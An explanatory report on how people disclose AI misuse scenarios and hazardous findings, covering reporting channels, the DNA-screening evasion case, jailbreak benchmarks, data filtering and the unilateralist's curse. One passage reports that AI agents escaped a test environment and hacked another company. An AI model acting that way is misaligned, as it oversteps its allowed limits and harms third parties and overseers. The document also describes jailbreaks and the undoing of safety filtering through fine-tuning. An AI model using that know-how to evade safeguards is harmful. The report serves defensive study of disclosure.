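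The FLARE-AI form begins with questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory. Reporters can download the finished report and send it themselves, or have FLARE-AI send it simultaneously to the recipients they choose from dozens of developers, agencies and databases.

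This addresses a problem, because Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both. If a jailbreak works on six companies' models and the finder tells only one, the other five may not learn of it until an attacker uses it. The new form's designers had not yet measured its effect on the number of reports or the speed of repairs, so it was too early to say how much it would help.

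FLARE-AI also accepts reports of hazards, so a misuse scenario would be eligible. Reporters can use it to alert six developers at once, but the same feature can also send a dangerous idea to databases that publish what they receive. Reporters choose the recipients, so they would need to know which ones to leave out.

#### Protecting the finder

A standard form does not give the researcher who files it legal protection. Longpre and colleagues call safe harbours for good-faith researchers "essential". Many software researchers worry about legal action, and AI researchers may have more to fear because demonstrating a dangerous capability can mean producing dangerous material. A developer's safe harbour cannot bind prosecutors or other developers whose models have the same flaw.

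Any legal protection also needs a definition of good faith. Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, suggests where to draw the line for people who find weaknesses in the tools that screen DNA orders. He would worry about anyone who did any of the following:

- published the weakness without a patch
- set an impossible deadline for fixing it
- refused to report it without a reward
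- tested someone's tool without permission
- created a real biological hazard in the process

The first two items are stricter than the norms of computer security, where finders such as Project Zero sometimes publish unpatched flaws. Millett thought it would be much harder to agree on what finders should do instead, and he called for a reliable reporting system. When he wrote this, a group led by Microsoft was already dealing with a weakness of this kind.

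### The DNA-screening case

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order could produce something dangerous. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign a dangerous protein so that the screening software no longer recognised it.

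The researchers told the DNA companies first. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they worked with the chief executives and chief scientists of two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to test the software. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, says that they sent the designs to four companies. Horvitz said on a Microsoft Research podcast that after the initial findings they quietly shared a paper with a few trusted contacts, including some in government. One official, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, came to the workshop with the paper in his hand and told Horvitz that he probably shouldn't distribute it.

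The group then had to decide who else to tell. They reasoned that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. This resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's point about counterfactual possession. The rule sensibly limits what a leak could add, but meeting it doesn't show that a person is trustworthy.

#### How long the repair took

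Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff, and the group decided to treat the problem like an unpatched software flaw. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with partners to develop tests and patches. That is more than three times Project Zero's 90-day deadline. The group delayed publication until the patches were in wide use. It released a preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, in December 2024. *Science* published the final paper on 2 October 2025, nearly two years after the discovery.

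The general idea was not secret during the embargo. The June 2024 CDDC proposal included a hypothetical example of an AI tool whose designs could get past DNA screening. The example may have come from interviews, but the proposal also cited a 2022 publication on the need for better screening methods. The embargo therefore probably protected the working method, and the proof that it succeeded, more than it protected the idea.

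*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the patches greatly improved detection of the designs most likely to work. According to The Tech, the patched software caught almost all of the potentially hazardous designs. Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, the same group later gave four patched tools a harder test. Two did well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades.

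#### How the group published it

Deciding what to publish took weeks of discussion with government agencies and biosecurity experts. Some wanted full openness so that other scientists could reproduce and build on the work, while others wanted to hold more back. *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague to reproduce. Horvitz was not surprised, because the group was trying to prevent the wrong people from reproducing the work.

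The compromise was to publish the paper but give the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation. Scientists who want access must state their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The material is divided into several tiers by hazard, and IBBIS can declassify it once the risk has fallen. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

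This case is good evidence that private disclosure can work outside ordinary software, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The weakness was in software, so patches could fix most of it. An industry consortium on DNA screening, founded in 2010, already had more than 40 member companies and organisations. Horvitz could also get the attention of chief executives and White House officials, which few finders can do.

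### What developers and governments share now

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Before then, companies had been reluctant to exchange test results because they feared leaking trade secrets and breaking competition law. The agreement covers only members, so an outsider with a scenario to report would have to persuade a member to pass it on.

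Some developers also have to tell governments how they manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) summarises the two main sets of rules. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing their approach, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice must send a similar framework to the EU AI Office.

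Both sets of rules allow developers to withhold sensitive material from the public. As passed in 2025, SB 53 lets a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Under the EU code, the AI Office sees the unredacted framework. If publication is necessary, the developer can release a summary that omits details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

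These provisions would let a developer describe a misuse scenario to officials without publishing it. They could also let a developer hide something merely embarrassing by calling it a trade secret. The EU arrangement guards against this better, because an official can compare the summary with the full text.

SB 53 also directed California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report "critical safety incidents". Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, so the channel is reasonably private. But it does not cover someone who has only thought of a possible attack, because no incident has occurred.

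#### Risks that nobody has listed

Developers' frameworks also do little to prepare them for new scenarios. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management, and the median score was 18 percent. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on familiar categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so some may do more in practice. Still, someone who reports a scenario outside the usual categories cannot count on the company having a process for it.

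Even a willing recipient would have trouble deciding which scenarios deserve attention. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts to study how to estimate catastrophic risks from AI. It found that scenarios had become more sophisticated, but that there were few good methods for estimating their likelihood or comparing them. A coordinator with 50 plausible scenarios would therefore have to rely heavily on judgement to choose the five most urgent.

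Jackson and colleagues want better quantitative models, independent evaluation, and institutions that can keep the models up to date. They also call for "transparent and tiered disclosure", in which different groups see different amounts of detail. Tiers are important because a risk model traces the steps from a hazard to harm. A good model would show defenders where to intervene, but an attacker could also use it to find the route most likely to succeed.

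### Where to send a scenario that no company owns

The table shows what the main channels would probably do with a new misuse scenario that involves several companies' products and some physical steps.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it is for | Likely result for the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's reporting form | Anyone | Flaws and incidents in its own products | The developer deals with the steps that use its model, if it accepts the report |
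| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities | Members hear about it if one of them raises it |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Developers and the public | Critical safety incidents | Outside its remit until an incident happens |
| EU AI Office | Developers covered by EU rules | Risk frameworks and serious incidents | Officials see it if a developer includes it |
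| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Flaws, hazards and incidents | It goes wherever the finder sends it |
| CDDC coordinator (proposed) | Anyone | Dangerous AI capabilities | The office finds a lead agency or keeps the case itself |

No existing channel is responsible for receiving the whole scenario and finding people to act on it. Gold Eagle does something similar for software flaws, but it would handle only the bugs in a scenario. CDDC comes closest, but its reports mainly cover what tests have shown a model can do, so a scenario with no test results might be a low priority there too. The finder could call a government hotline, but the CDDC researchers pointed out that AI experts don't normally staff those.

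For now, the finder would probably have to report any flaws to the products' owners and send the rest to whoever controls the main physical obstacle, such as a supplier or a health agency. This limits how much each recipient learns, but only the finder can see how the parts fit together, so a step that looks minor by itself may get little attention.

The DNA-screening case suggests reporting first to the people who run the defence, even if the danger comes from AI. Horvitz and Wittmann went to the DNA suppliers because the suppliers could stop a dangerous order whichever AI tool had designed the sequence. If a scenario has no such checkpoint, or nobody is in charge of the checkpoint, the finder has to rely on personal contacts to reach someone who can act.

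## Methods for limiting who sees hazardous details

The finder has to choose a recipient and decide how much detail that person gets. Later readers may need much less. The table lists the main methods from mildest to strictest.

| Method | How it makes an attack less likely | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| General wording | A hostile reader has to work out the plan alone | Defenders cannot check the claim or build a specific fix | The idea itself is the danger, or an AI system fills in the details |
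| Pooled results | Attackers do not learn which product is weakest | Customers do not learn it either | Someone works out one product's result from two published averages |
| Redaction | The plan lacks its hardest step | Other experts cannot reproduce the work | The gap shows attackers where to look |
| Delay | Defences are ready before attackers start | Other defenders lose time | Someone leaks or rediscovers the information, or the defence never arrives |
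| Leaving out citations | Fewer hostile people come across dangerous work | Readers cannot check the claim | A search engine finds the work anyway |
| Managed access | Only vetted people see the details | Staff time, and some unfair refusals | A vetted person leaks or misuses them |
| Non-publication | Nobody outside the group learns anything | Nobody outside can correct mistakes or prepare | Someone else makes the same discovery |

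People often combine these methods. The DNA-screening researchers, for example, delayed their paper and then put its most sensitive data under managed access.

### Deciding which details matter

Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing information in the way that most favours defenders. They also recommend that scientists try to predict which projects will produce dangerous information, and work out how much that information would help good and bad actors. Prediction comes first because imposing secrecy late can backfire, as it did with *Spycatcher*.

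One way to decide which details are most dangerous is to compare a harmful project to a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. That piece may be a practical skill rather than an experimental result.

Suppose a plan has four steps, and a reader working alone has an 80 percent chance of completing each of three of them but only a 5 percent chance of completing the other. The chance of completing all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05, or about 2.6 percent. Explaining one of the easy steps raises that chance to 3.2 percent, while explaining the hard one raises it to 51 percent. Deleting pages of easily found facts therefore offers very little protection if the paper still includes the one trick that took an expert months to work out.

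### General wording

In 2018, scientists reported making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in the laboratory. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, accepts that the work was physically harmless and that specialists already knew it could be done. But few other people would have inferred this from the earlier research, and news articles about horsepox stated it outright.

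He suggests two ways the team might have avoided this. It could have reported how well the virus worked as a vaccine without mentioning where the virus came from. Or other researchers could have demonstrated the technique on a virus of similar size that had no especially deadly relative. The first option has a serious drawback, because readers could not fully judge or repeat an experiment whose starting material was secret. The second has a much smaller one, but researchers would need advice before starting the experiment.

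Lewis and colleagues describe milder forms of vagueness, such as not pointing out how someone might misuse a discovery, or writing in jargon that only specialists follow. They concede that this protection may weaken as science becomes more accessible. It has probably weakened a good deal already, because chatbots can explain most jargon.

### Pooled results and the MLCommons benchmark

In October 2026 MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems, had to decide how much to reveal about the weaknesses of eight downloadable models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the test and the decision. The researchers gave the models 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories ranging from defamation to indiscriminate weapons. When they repeated the requests in versions altered by known jailbreaks, the share of unsafe answers rose from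 11.08 to 18.65 percent.

MLCommons published an overall result for each model. It also published results for each category of harm and each broad kind of attack, averaged across all the models. It withheld the prompts, the code, and each model's results within each category.

Eight models and 11 categories give 88 results, but MLCommons in effect published only the average for each model and each category. These averages show that one model is weak overall and that safeguards against weapons requests tend to weaken under attack. Most of the 88 results cannot be worked out from the averages, so readers cannot look up which model would be most useful to someone who wants a weapon.

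#### Why the team held results back

Maple and colleagues treated every disclosure as irreversible, since nobody can take back a published result. They judged each item by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical one. For each category, they considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, and whether the content had any lawful use. They also considered whether attackers mainly lacked information or materials, and how sophisticated those attackers were likely to be.

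MLCommons expects to publish different levels of detail for the two categories that received the closest scrutiny. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than pooled results. It expects to publish results for each model on child sexual exploitation eventually, because child safety experts advised that these would help the organisations that respond to such abuse.

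It did not do so in October because the measurements were too rough. A member organisation had proposed publishing results this sensitive only with margins of error, and MLCommons agreed. The automated grader still made more mistakes than the team's target allowed, and 24 requests per category is a small sample. If a model gave unsafe answers to five of 24 requests, its true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 40 percent. Publishing such a figure could direct attackers to a model and unfairly damage its developer, even if the model was no weaker than its rivals.

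#### What pooling costs

A hospital choosing between the eight models cannot see which one handles questions about self-harm best. Outsiders also have trouble telling why MLCommons withheld a particular item, because keeping prompts secret also prevents developers from training their models to pass the test without making them safer in general. MLCommons reserves the full evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, and a member organisation has reviewed the attack code. A review by someone outside the consortium would be more convincing.

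Pooling can also fail to hide a single model's results if readers can compare two releases. Suppose the average rate of unsafe answers is 20 percent across eight models. The next edition drops one model, and the average for the same seven others is 15 percent. If nothing else has changed, the dropped model's rate was (8 × 20) − (7 × 15), or 55 percent. Anyone who publishes pooled results regularly has to check each release against all the earlier ones.

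### Redaction and public reports

Redaction lets an author publish a finding without the parts that would help an attacker, but whoever does the redacting may have other reasons to keep something quiet. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) considers this problem for independent evaluators who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee, and compares four levels of public reporting.

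| Level | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that an assessment took place | The company faces no public pressure to fix problems |
| Statement | The company, the purpose and the dates | Readers may wrongly assume that all was well |
| Summary | The scope, main findings, limits and recommendations | Readers cannot examine the evidence |
| Detailed report | The methods, evidence and open questions as well | More chance of exposing a vulnerability, and more to argue about before publication |

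Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad. The evaluators would control the text and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The rule is sensible for misuse scenarios too, because readers would know that something important was missing without learning what it was. But disclosing the redaction may also tell attackers there is something worth looking for.

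Practice has been looser than this. In the summer of 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. The terms let OpenAI redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms, though the published report did discuss how much the redactions mattered. In a separate report on several developers, METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

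Some companies might also want an exit clause that would let them block publication of the findings and release only the purpose and dates. Offering one could persuade more companies to take part. But a company would be most likely to use the clause when the findings were bad, so a statement giving only the purpose and dates would not be reassuring.

### Delay

Delay protects people only if somebody uses the time to build a defence and the information stays private until then. In biology, a journal may not be able to keep the information private. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, point out that many scientists now post a preprint, a version of the paper that has not been through a journal's review. A journal achieves little by delaying a paper that is already public as a preprint. They cite an analysis in which 68 percent of preprint servers screened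 papers in some way before posting them, for varying purposes.

A delay that looks cautious in an ordinary year could also lead to deaths during an outbreak. The preprint server medRxiv had historically turned away work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it began accepting such work on the virus responsible because health workers needed to learn about new variants quickly.

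### Leaving out citations

Authors can also make hazardous work harder to find by not citing it. Esvelt mentions that dangerous biological information is freely available online, then tells readers he has deliberately left out the references. He argues that each citation of a public hazard, though it seems almost harmless, adds to a "tragedy of the commons" in which the worst technical details become easy for anyone to find.

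Suppose each citation of a dangerous paper has a 0.1 percent chance of leading a particular attacker to it. An author can reasonably regard that chance as negligible. But if 500 authors cite the paper, and the chances are independent, the attacker has about a 39 percent chance of finding it (1 − 0.999^500).

The method is hard to sustain because, by the same calculation, one author who leaves out the reference lowers the total risk by very little, while readers lose the means to check the claim. The benefit depends on most authors, editors and journalists following the same norm, and even then a determined reader can search for the subject directly. The norm is probably most useful for obscure work. Esvelt himself cites the horsepox paper, which news coverage had already made well known.

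### Managed access

Under managed access, vetted people can use the hazardous material on stated conditions. Medicine has long done this to protect patients' privacy. Smith and Sandbrink describe the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a British database of family doctors' records, which screens applicants and reviews their plans. By contrast, GISAID, a major platform for sharing influenza and coronavirus sequences, required users to sign an agreement with no mention of the purpose of their research.

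Several arrangements can reduce how much even an approved user sees:

- The researcher sends in a program, the database runs it, and only the results come back.
- The owner of a hazardous model lets people use it through a connection that blocks dangerous requests.
- The authors share simulated data, or a less risky part of the real data.
- The authors publish a checksum, a short code computed from the data file. Anyone who later receives the file can confirm that it is the same one, though not that its contents are correct.

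Esvelt proposes something similar for companies that make DNA to order. Each company would turn short pieces of an order into codes that are very hard to reverse, and a network of servers would compare the codes with a coded list of dangerous sequences. The company could keep its customers' orders secret and would not need to see the list. Ideally, no expert who added to the list would know what the others had added, so no single person could leak all of it.

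Access controls have their own problems. Scientists have criticised a US database of genetic information for being needlessly difficult to access. Smith and Sandbrink warn that judging applicants by their institution's record may be unfair to people in countries with fewer established institutions. This criterion would also exclude many independent researchers who might find a misuse scenario. And vetting only reduces the number of people who could leak hazardous details. Smith and Sandbrink say the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States were probably carried out by one person with training and access to biological research materials.

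#### How much to tell an outside evaluator

AI companies face the same choice when they ask outsiders to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, set out three levels of disclosure for four kinds of information. Some of their examples are:

| Information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
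|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which hazardous topics the company included or left out | How much hazardous material remains after filtering | A full breakdown, with controlled searches |
| How the model runs | Its standing instructions and tools | Private settings and tool configurations | The design of the software around it |
| The company's own tests | Brief assertions about the results | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports and transcripts |
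| Safeguards | A list of safeguards and known weaknesses | How well each filter performs | Direct access to the filters and their training data |

At the minimal level of access, an evaluator may get little more than a yes or no. OpenAI, for instance, assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Full transcripts would let METR check such a claim, but they might contain the names of particular pathogens or reveal a weakness in a safeguard. One proposal is to remove sensitive details not central to the result and send the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security. Confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire, and logs of who opened each file would add protection.

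A company can choose a different level for each row. It could explain its test methods in full, which helps an evaluator judge the result, and still withhold the transcripts of its biology tests. This is better than a single rule for everything because a company can often make a claim credible without releasing the dangerous details.

### Non-publication and internal secrecy

The strictest method makes secrecy the default. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all information about nuclear weapons until the government declassified it. Biologists, by contrast, normally publish unless someone objects.

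A few AI safety groups have voluntarily adopted secrecy rules. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in California, announced in November 2018 that it would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. In December 2020 it said that its senior staff had become more pessimistic about the research done under this policy. Conjecture, a London company, published an internal policy in July 2022 with three levels of disclosure: secret, private and public. Both groups were mainly concerned with ideas that might speed up the development of powerful AI, but the same rules could cover a misuse scenario.

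These policies provide little evidence about how well secrecy works. The institute's research may have stalled for reasons unrelated to secrecy, and outsiders cannot check because the results are unpublished. Three levels are probably more practical than one default, because staff can discuss a moderately sensitive idea with colleagues without giving everyone access to the most dangerous ones.

### What happened in three biology cases

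The disputes over mousepox, bird flu and botulinum toxin tested some of these methods.

| Case | What scientists withheld | For how long | Whether it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox, 2001 | Nothing | Not applicable | Nobody tried it |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2011 | The details of two experiments | Eight to nine months after the first public talk | The main result was already public |
| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | The genetic sequence | The plan was to wait for a treatment | It slowed defenders, and the reason for it was mistaken |

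The mousepox researchers published their result, and it is unclear what secrecy would have achieved. Another group at the same institution thought scientists could have predicted the result and the researchers should not have attempted the work. If scientists could have predicted it, a capable attacker could have too. Lewis and colleagues also mention stories of researchers who got surprising results and quietly destroyed their virus stocks. If the stories are true, not publishing may have worked in those cases, though nobody can check how dangerous the results were.

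The virologist Ron Fouchier described his bird flu work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before a US advisory board recommended against publishing it. His talk had already made the idea public, so only the details could still be kept secret. Scientists paused similar research, the Dutch government tried to use export controls, and officials from several countries met to discuss the problem. Two papers on this research appeared in May and June 2012.

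The pause eventually led to new policies for vetting such experiments before funding them, which may have been its most useful result. But the dispute also made the research famous. A confidential review before the experiments began, which Esvelt recommends for some virus research, could have raised the same questions with far less publicity.

In the botulinum case, the mistaken claim about antitoxins stood until a correction appeared in print in 2016, two years after the original papers. Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary warning that it is unethical to obstruct rival researchers for personal or commercial reasons. Managed access might have avoided much of the delay by letting a few other trusted laboratories see the sequence.

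### Keeping hazardous text out of AI training data

Even a scenario that few people read can reach an attacker through a chatbot that learned from it. Developers can reduce this risk by removing hazardous documents before training a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this method by training several language models from scratch, using relatively harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

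Their filter began with a list of suspicious terms. The stricter version removed any document containing at least two of them, about 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, a milder version passed suspicious documents to a small AI classifier, which kept those that looked like ordinary biology. This version removed only about 5 percent of the documents in that stage. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

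The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on a narrower set of texts. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, or about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Fine-tuning can usually undo safeguards that developers add after training within several hundred steps.

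#### What filtering cannot do

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. They think an attacker would have more trouble collecting good training material, since the public research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They kept the removed documents private because releasing them would have given an attacker a ready-made collection.

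The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the tests used multiple-choice questions rather than realistic tasks. Filtering did not stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination withstood both further training and hazardous information in the prompt. Filtering can therefore keep a model from teaching a published scenario to someone who has never seen it, but it does little to stop the model from helping someone who has a copy.

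Filtering probably suits data hazards better than idea hazards. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. An idea that fits in one sentence may appear in thousands of news stories, and a filter would have to catch nearly all of them.

#### Later results

Filtering may work better when combined with other methods. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered a model's training data and also trained the model to get worse at predicting the unwanted text, using medical writing as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In a model with one billion parameters, restoring the lost ability took more than 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. This result may not hold for the largest models or for hazardous material.

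The evidence is less encouraging for AI models that specialise in biology. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that attackers may be able to recover harmful capabilities that developers tried to filter out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering made models worse on viral proteins but not on other proteins, and that the effect was stronger in larger models. These results are compatible, because filtering can work well at release and still be undone later.

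If a model runs on the developer's servers, filtering need not deprive legitimate researchers of the information. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could keep the removed knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. This would not work for a downloadable model, because its users can connect it to any database they like.

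## Who decides whether to publish, and what secrecy costs

Every method of limiting circulation works only if the people who have the information cooperate. If 20 people have thought of the same misuse scenario and 19 keep quiet, the twentieth can still make it public by posting it online.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, a harmful act happens more often than it should, even if none of them is biased. Each person estimates how much good publishing would do. Some guess too high and others too low, and the person with the highest guess publishes. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

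Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb, but believed that secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong.

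### How the risk grows with numbers

Suppose that publishing a scenario would do more harm than good, and that each of *n* people has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes follows the same formula as the chance of a leak:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 20 people each independently have a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish a scenario, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them will publish it.

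In Bostrom and colleagues' model, *p* depends on how harmful publication would be compared with the typical size of people's errors. The table applies this model with errors that follow a bell curve. A harm of 1 equals one standard deviation of those errors.

| Harm from publishing | One person misjudges it | At least one of 4 does | At least one of 20 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 97% |
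| 2 | 2.3% | 9% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.7% |

People rarely misjudge a disclosure that is obviously terrible, so the curse mostly affects cases where reasonable people disagree. Scenarios of mass harm can be among those cases. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that rare disasters leave little data, so people can reach very different conclusions about them. Larger errors move a scenario up the table even if the harm stays the same.

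#### Shared mistakes and vetoes

The formula also assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas acknowledge in a footnote to an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), that real people's information probably overlaps. Twenty biologists who trained on the same textbooks may all miss the same danger.

A simple way to include this is to suppose that, with probability *c*, all 20 people share a single judgement, and that otherwise they judge independently. The chance of publication becomes

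*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*].

With *c* at 50 percent, the risk in the earlier example falls from 64 to 35 percent. If all 20 people always share the same judgement, the risk is 5 percent, the same as for one person.

Requiring everybody to agree before publishing reduces harmful disclosures, but it also lets one person's mistake block a useful warning. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. If 20 people each independently have a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking a useful warning harmful, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will veto it.

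| Rule for 20 people | Harmful scenario gets out, independent errors | Useful warning gets blocked, independent errors | Harmful scenario gets out, *c* = 50% | Useful warning gets blocked, *c* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can publish | 64% | About 0 | 35% | 2.5% |
| A majority decides | About 0 | About 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Anyone can veto | About 0 | 64% | 2.5% | 35% |

A majority vote does best overall, but no voting rule can correct a mistake that everyone shares. Someone who wants a second opinion should therefore ask people with different training, even if nearby colleagues are easier to reach.

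### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. The simplest way is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. With a misuse scenario, however, sharing may itself do the harm, and the people who have had the idea may not know about each other.

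Someone who cannot consult anybody can still allow for the curse, just as a sensible bidder offers less than the prize seems to be worth. The finder assumes that everyone else who knows the scenario has decided against publishing, and asks whether publishing still looks like a good idea. In one worked example, two people should each publish only if the apparent benefit is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. A finder who thinks publication would be slightly helpful should therefore keep quiet. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people could do the full calculation, which requires a guess at how many others know, but it is easy to remember that the adjustment should be against publishing.

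A third approach lets people keep their own opinions but leaves the decision to the group. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". Letting the tallest person decide would remove most of the bias, because height is unrelated to optimism, but nobody would accept that rule. Bostrom and colleagues suggest following existing laws or customs, holding a majority vote, or imagining how a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause held until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

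Outsiders cannot vote on whether to release a secret scenario without being told what it is. The 2013 version suggests that those who know the scenario should imagine that everyone else knew it too, and ask whether a majority would want it released in the real world, where it is still secret. This exercise leaks nothing, but people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, so talking to even a few people is probably better.

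#### Whether acting alone has usually been good

The main objection to the principle is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most colleagues with access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have improved the historical record. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, builds on that concession.

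Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies discouraged independent thinking so strongly that a bias towards acting alone may have been a useful correction. Scientists now win prizes for being first, so that correction may no longer be needed.

Armstrong's more practical objection is that institutions often manage the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because years of testing will catch most dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and in 2016 he expected future AI to involve all three. Once a misuse scenario is published, there is no later stage of testing at which someone can stop it. The historical objection is also weaker here, since Ellsberg's documents embarrassed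 a government but did not give readers a plan for killing people.

### A committee that has to explain itself

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Navaie proposed a procedure for AI safety researchers who want to withhold part of their work. He worried that without one, researchers and companies could use "information hazard" as an excuse to hide whatever they preferred not to show.

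A committee would rule on each restriction, with at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study, and an outside subject expert as members. A company could use its own safety team instead of the outside expert when the relevant knowledge was proprietary, but it would still need a named external reviewer if the study claimed to reduce catastrophic risk. When a claim would be used to justify releasing a system or making policy, a standing body would decide and keep minutes, much as ethics boards do for medical research.

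The members would complete and sign a record with five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
2. How plausible the misuse is, and how much harm to expect
3. Whether redaction, pooled results or controlled access would reduce the risk
4. The level of disclosure they chose
5. A date or condition for reconsidering the decision

A missing part would be a reason to refuse the restriction. The committee would then publish a log entry with the level of disclosure, the review date, the general categories of withheld material and the members' names. Anyone could challenge the decision, the committee's independence, or a restriction still in place after its review date. At least half of the committee hearing the challenge would be new to the case.

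The review date may be the most useful part, because secrecy otherwise tends to continue until someone objects, and few people know enough to object. Publishing the fact that something has been withheld also lets outsiders challenge the decision and question the people named. However, the log could create an attention hazard if its categories were too narrow. An attacker would learn very little from "biology" but could learn where to look from the name of a particular technique.

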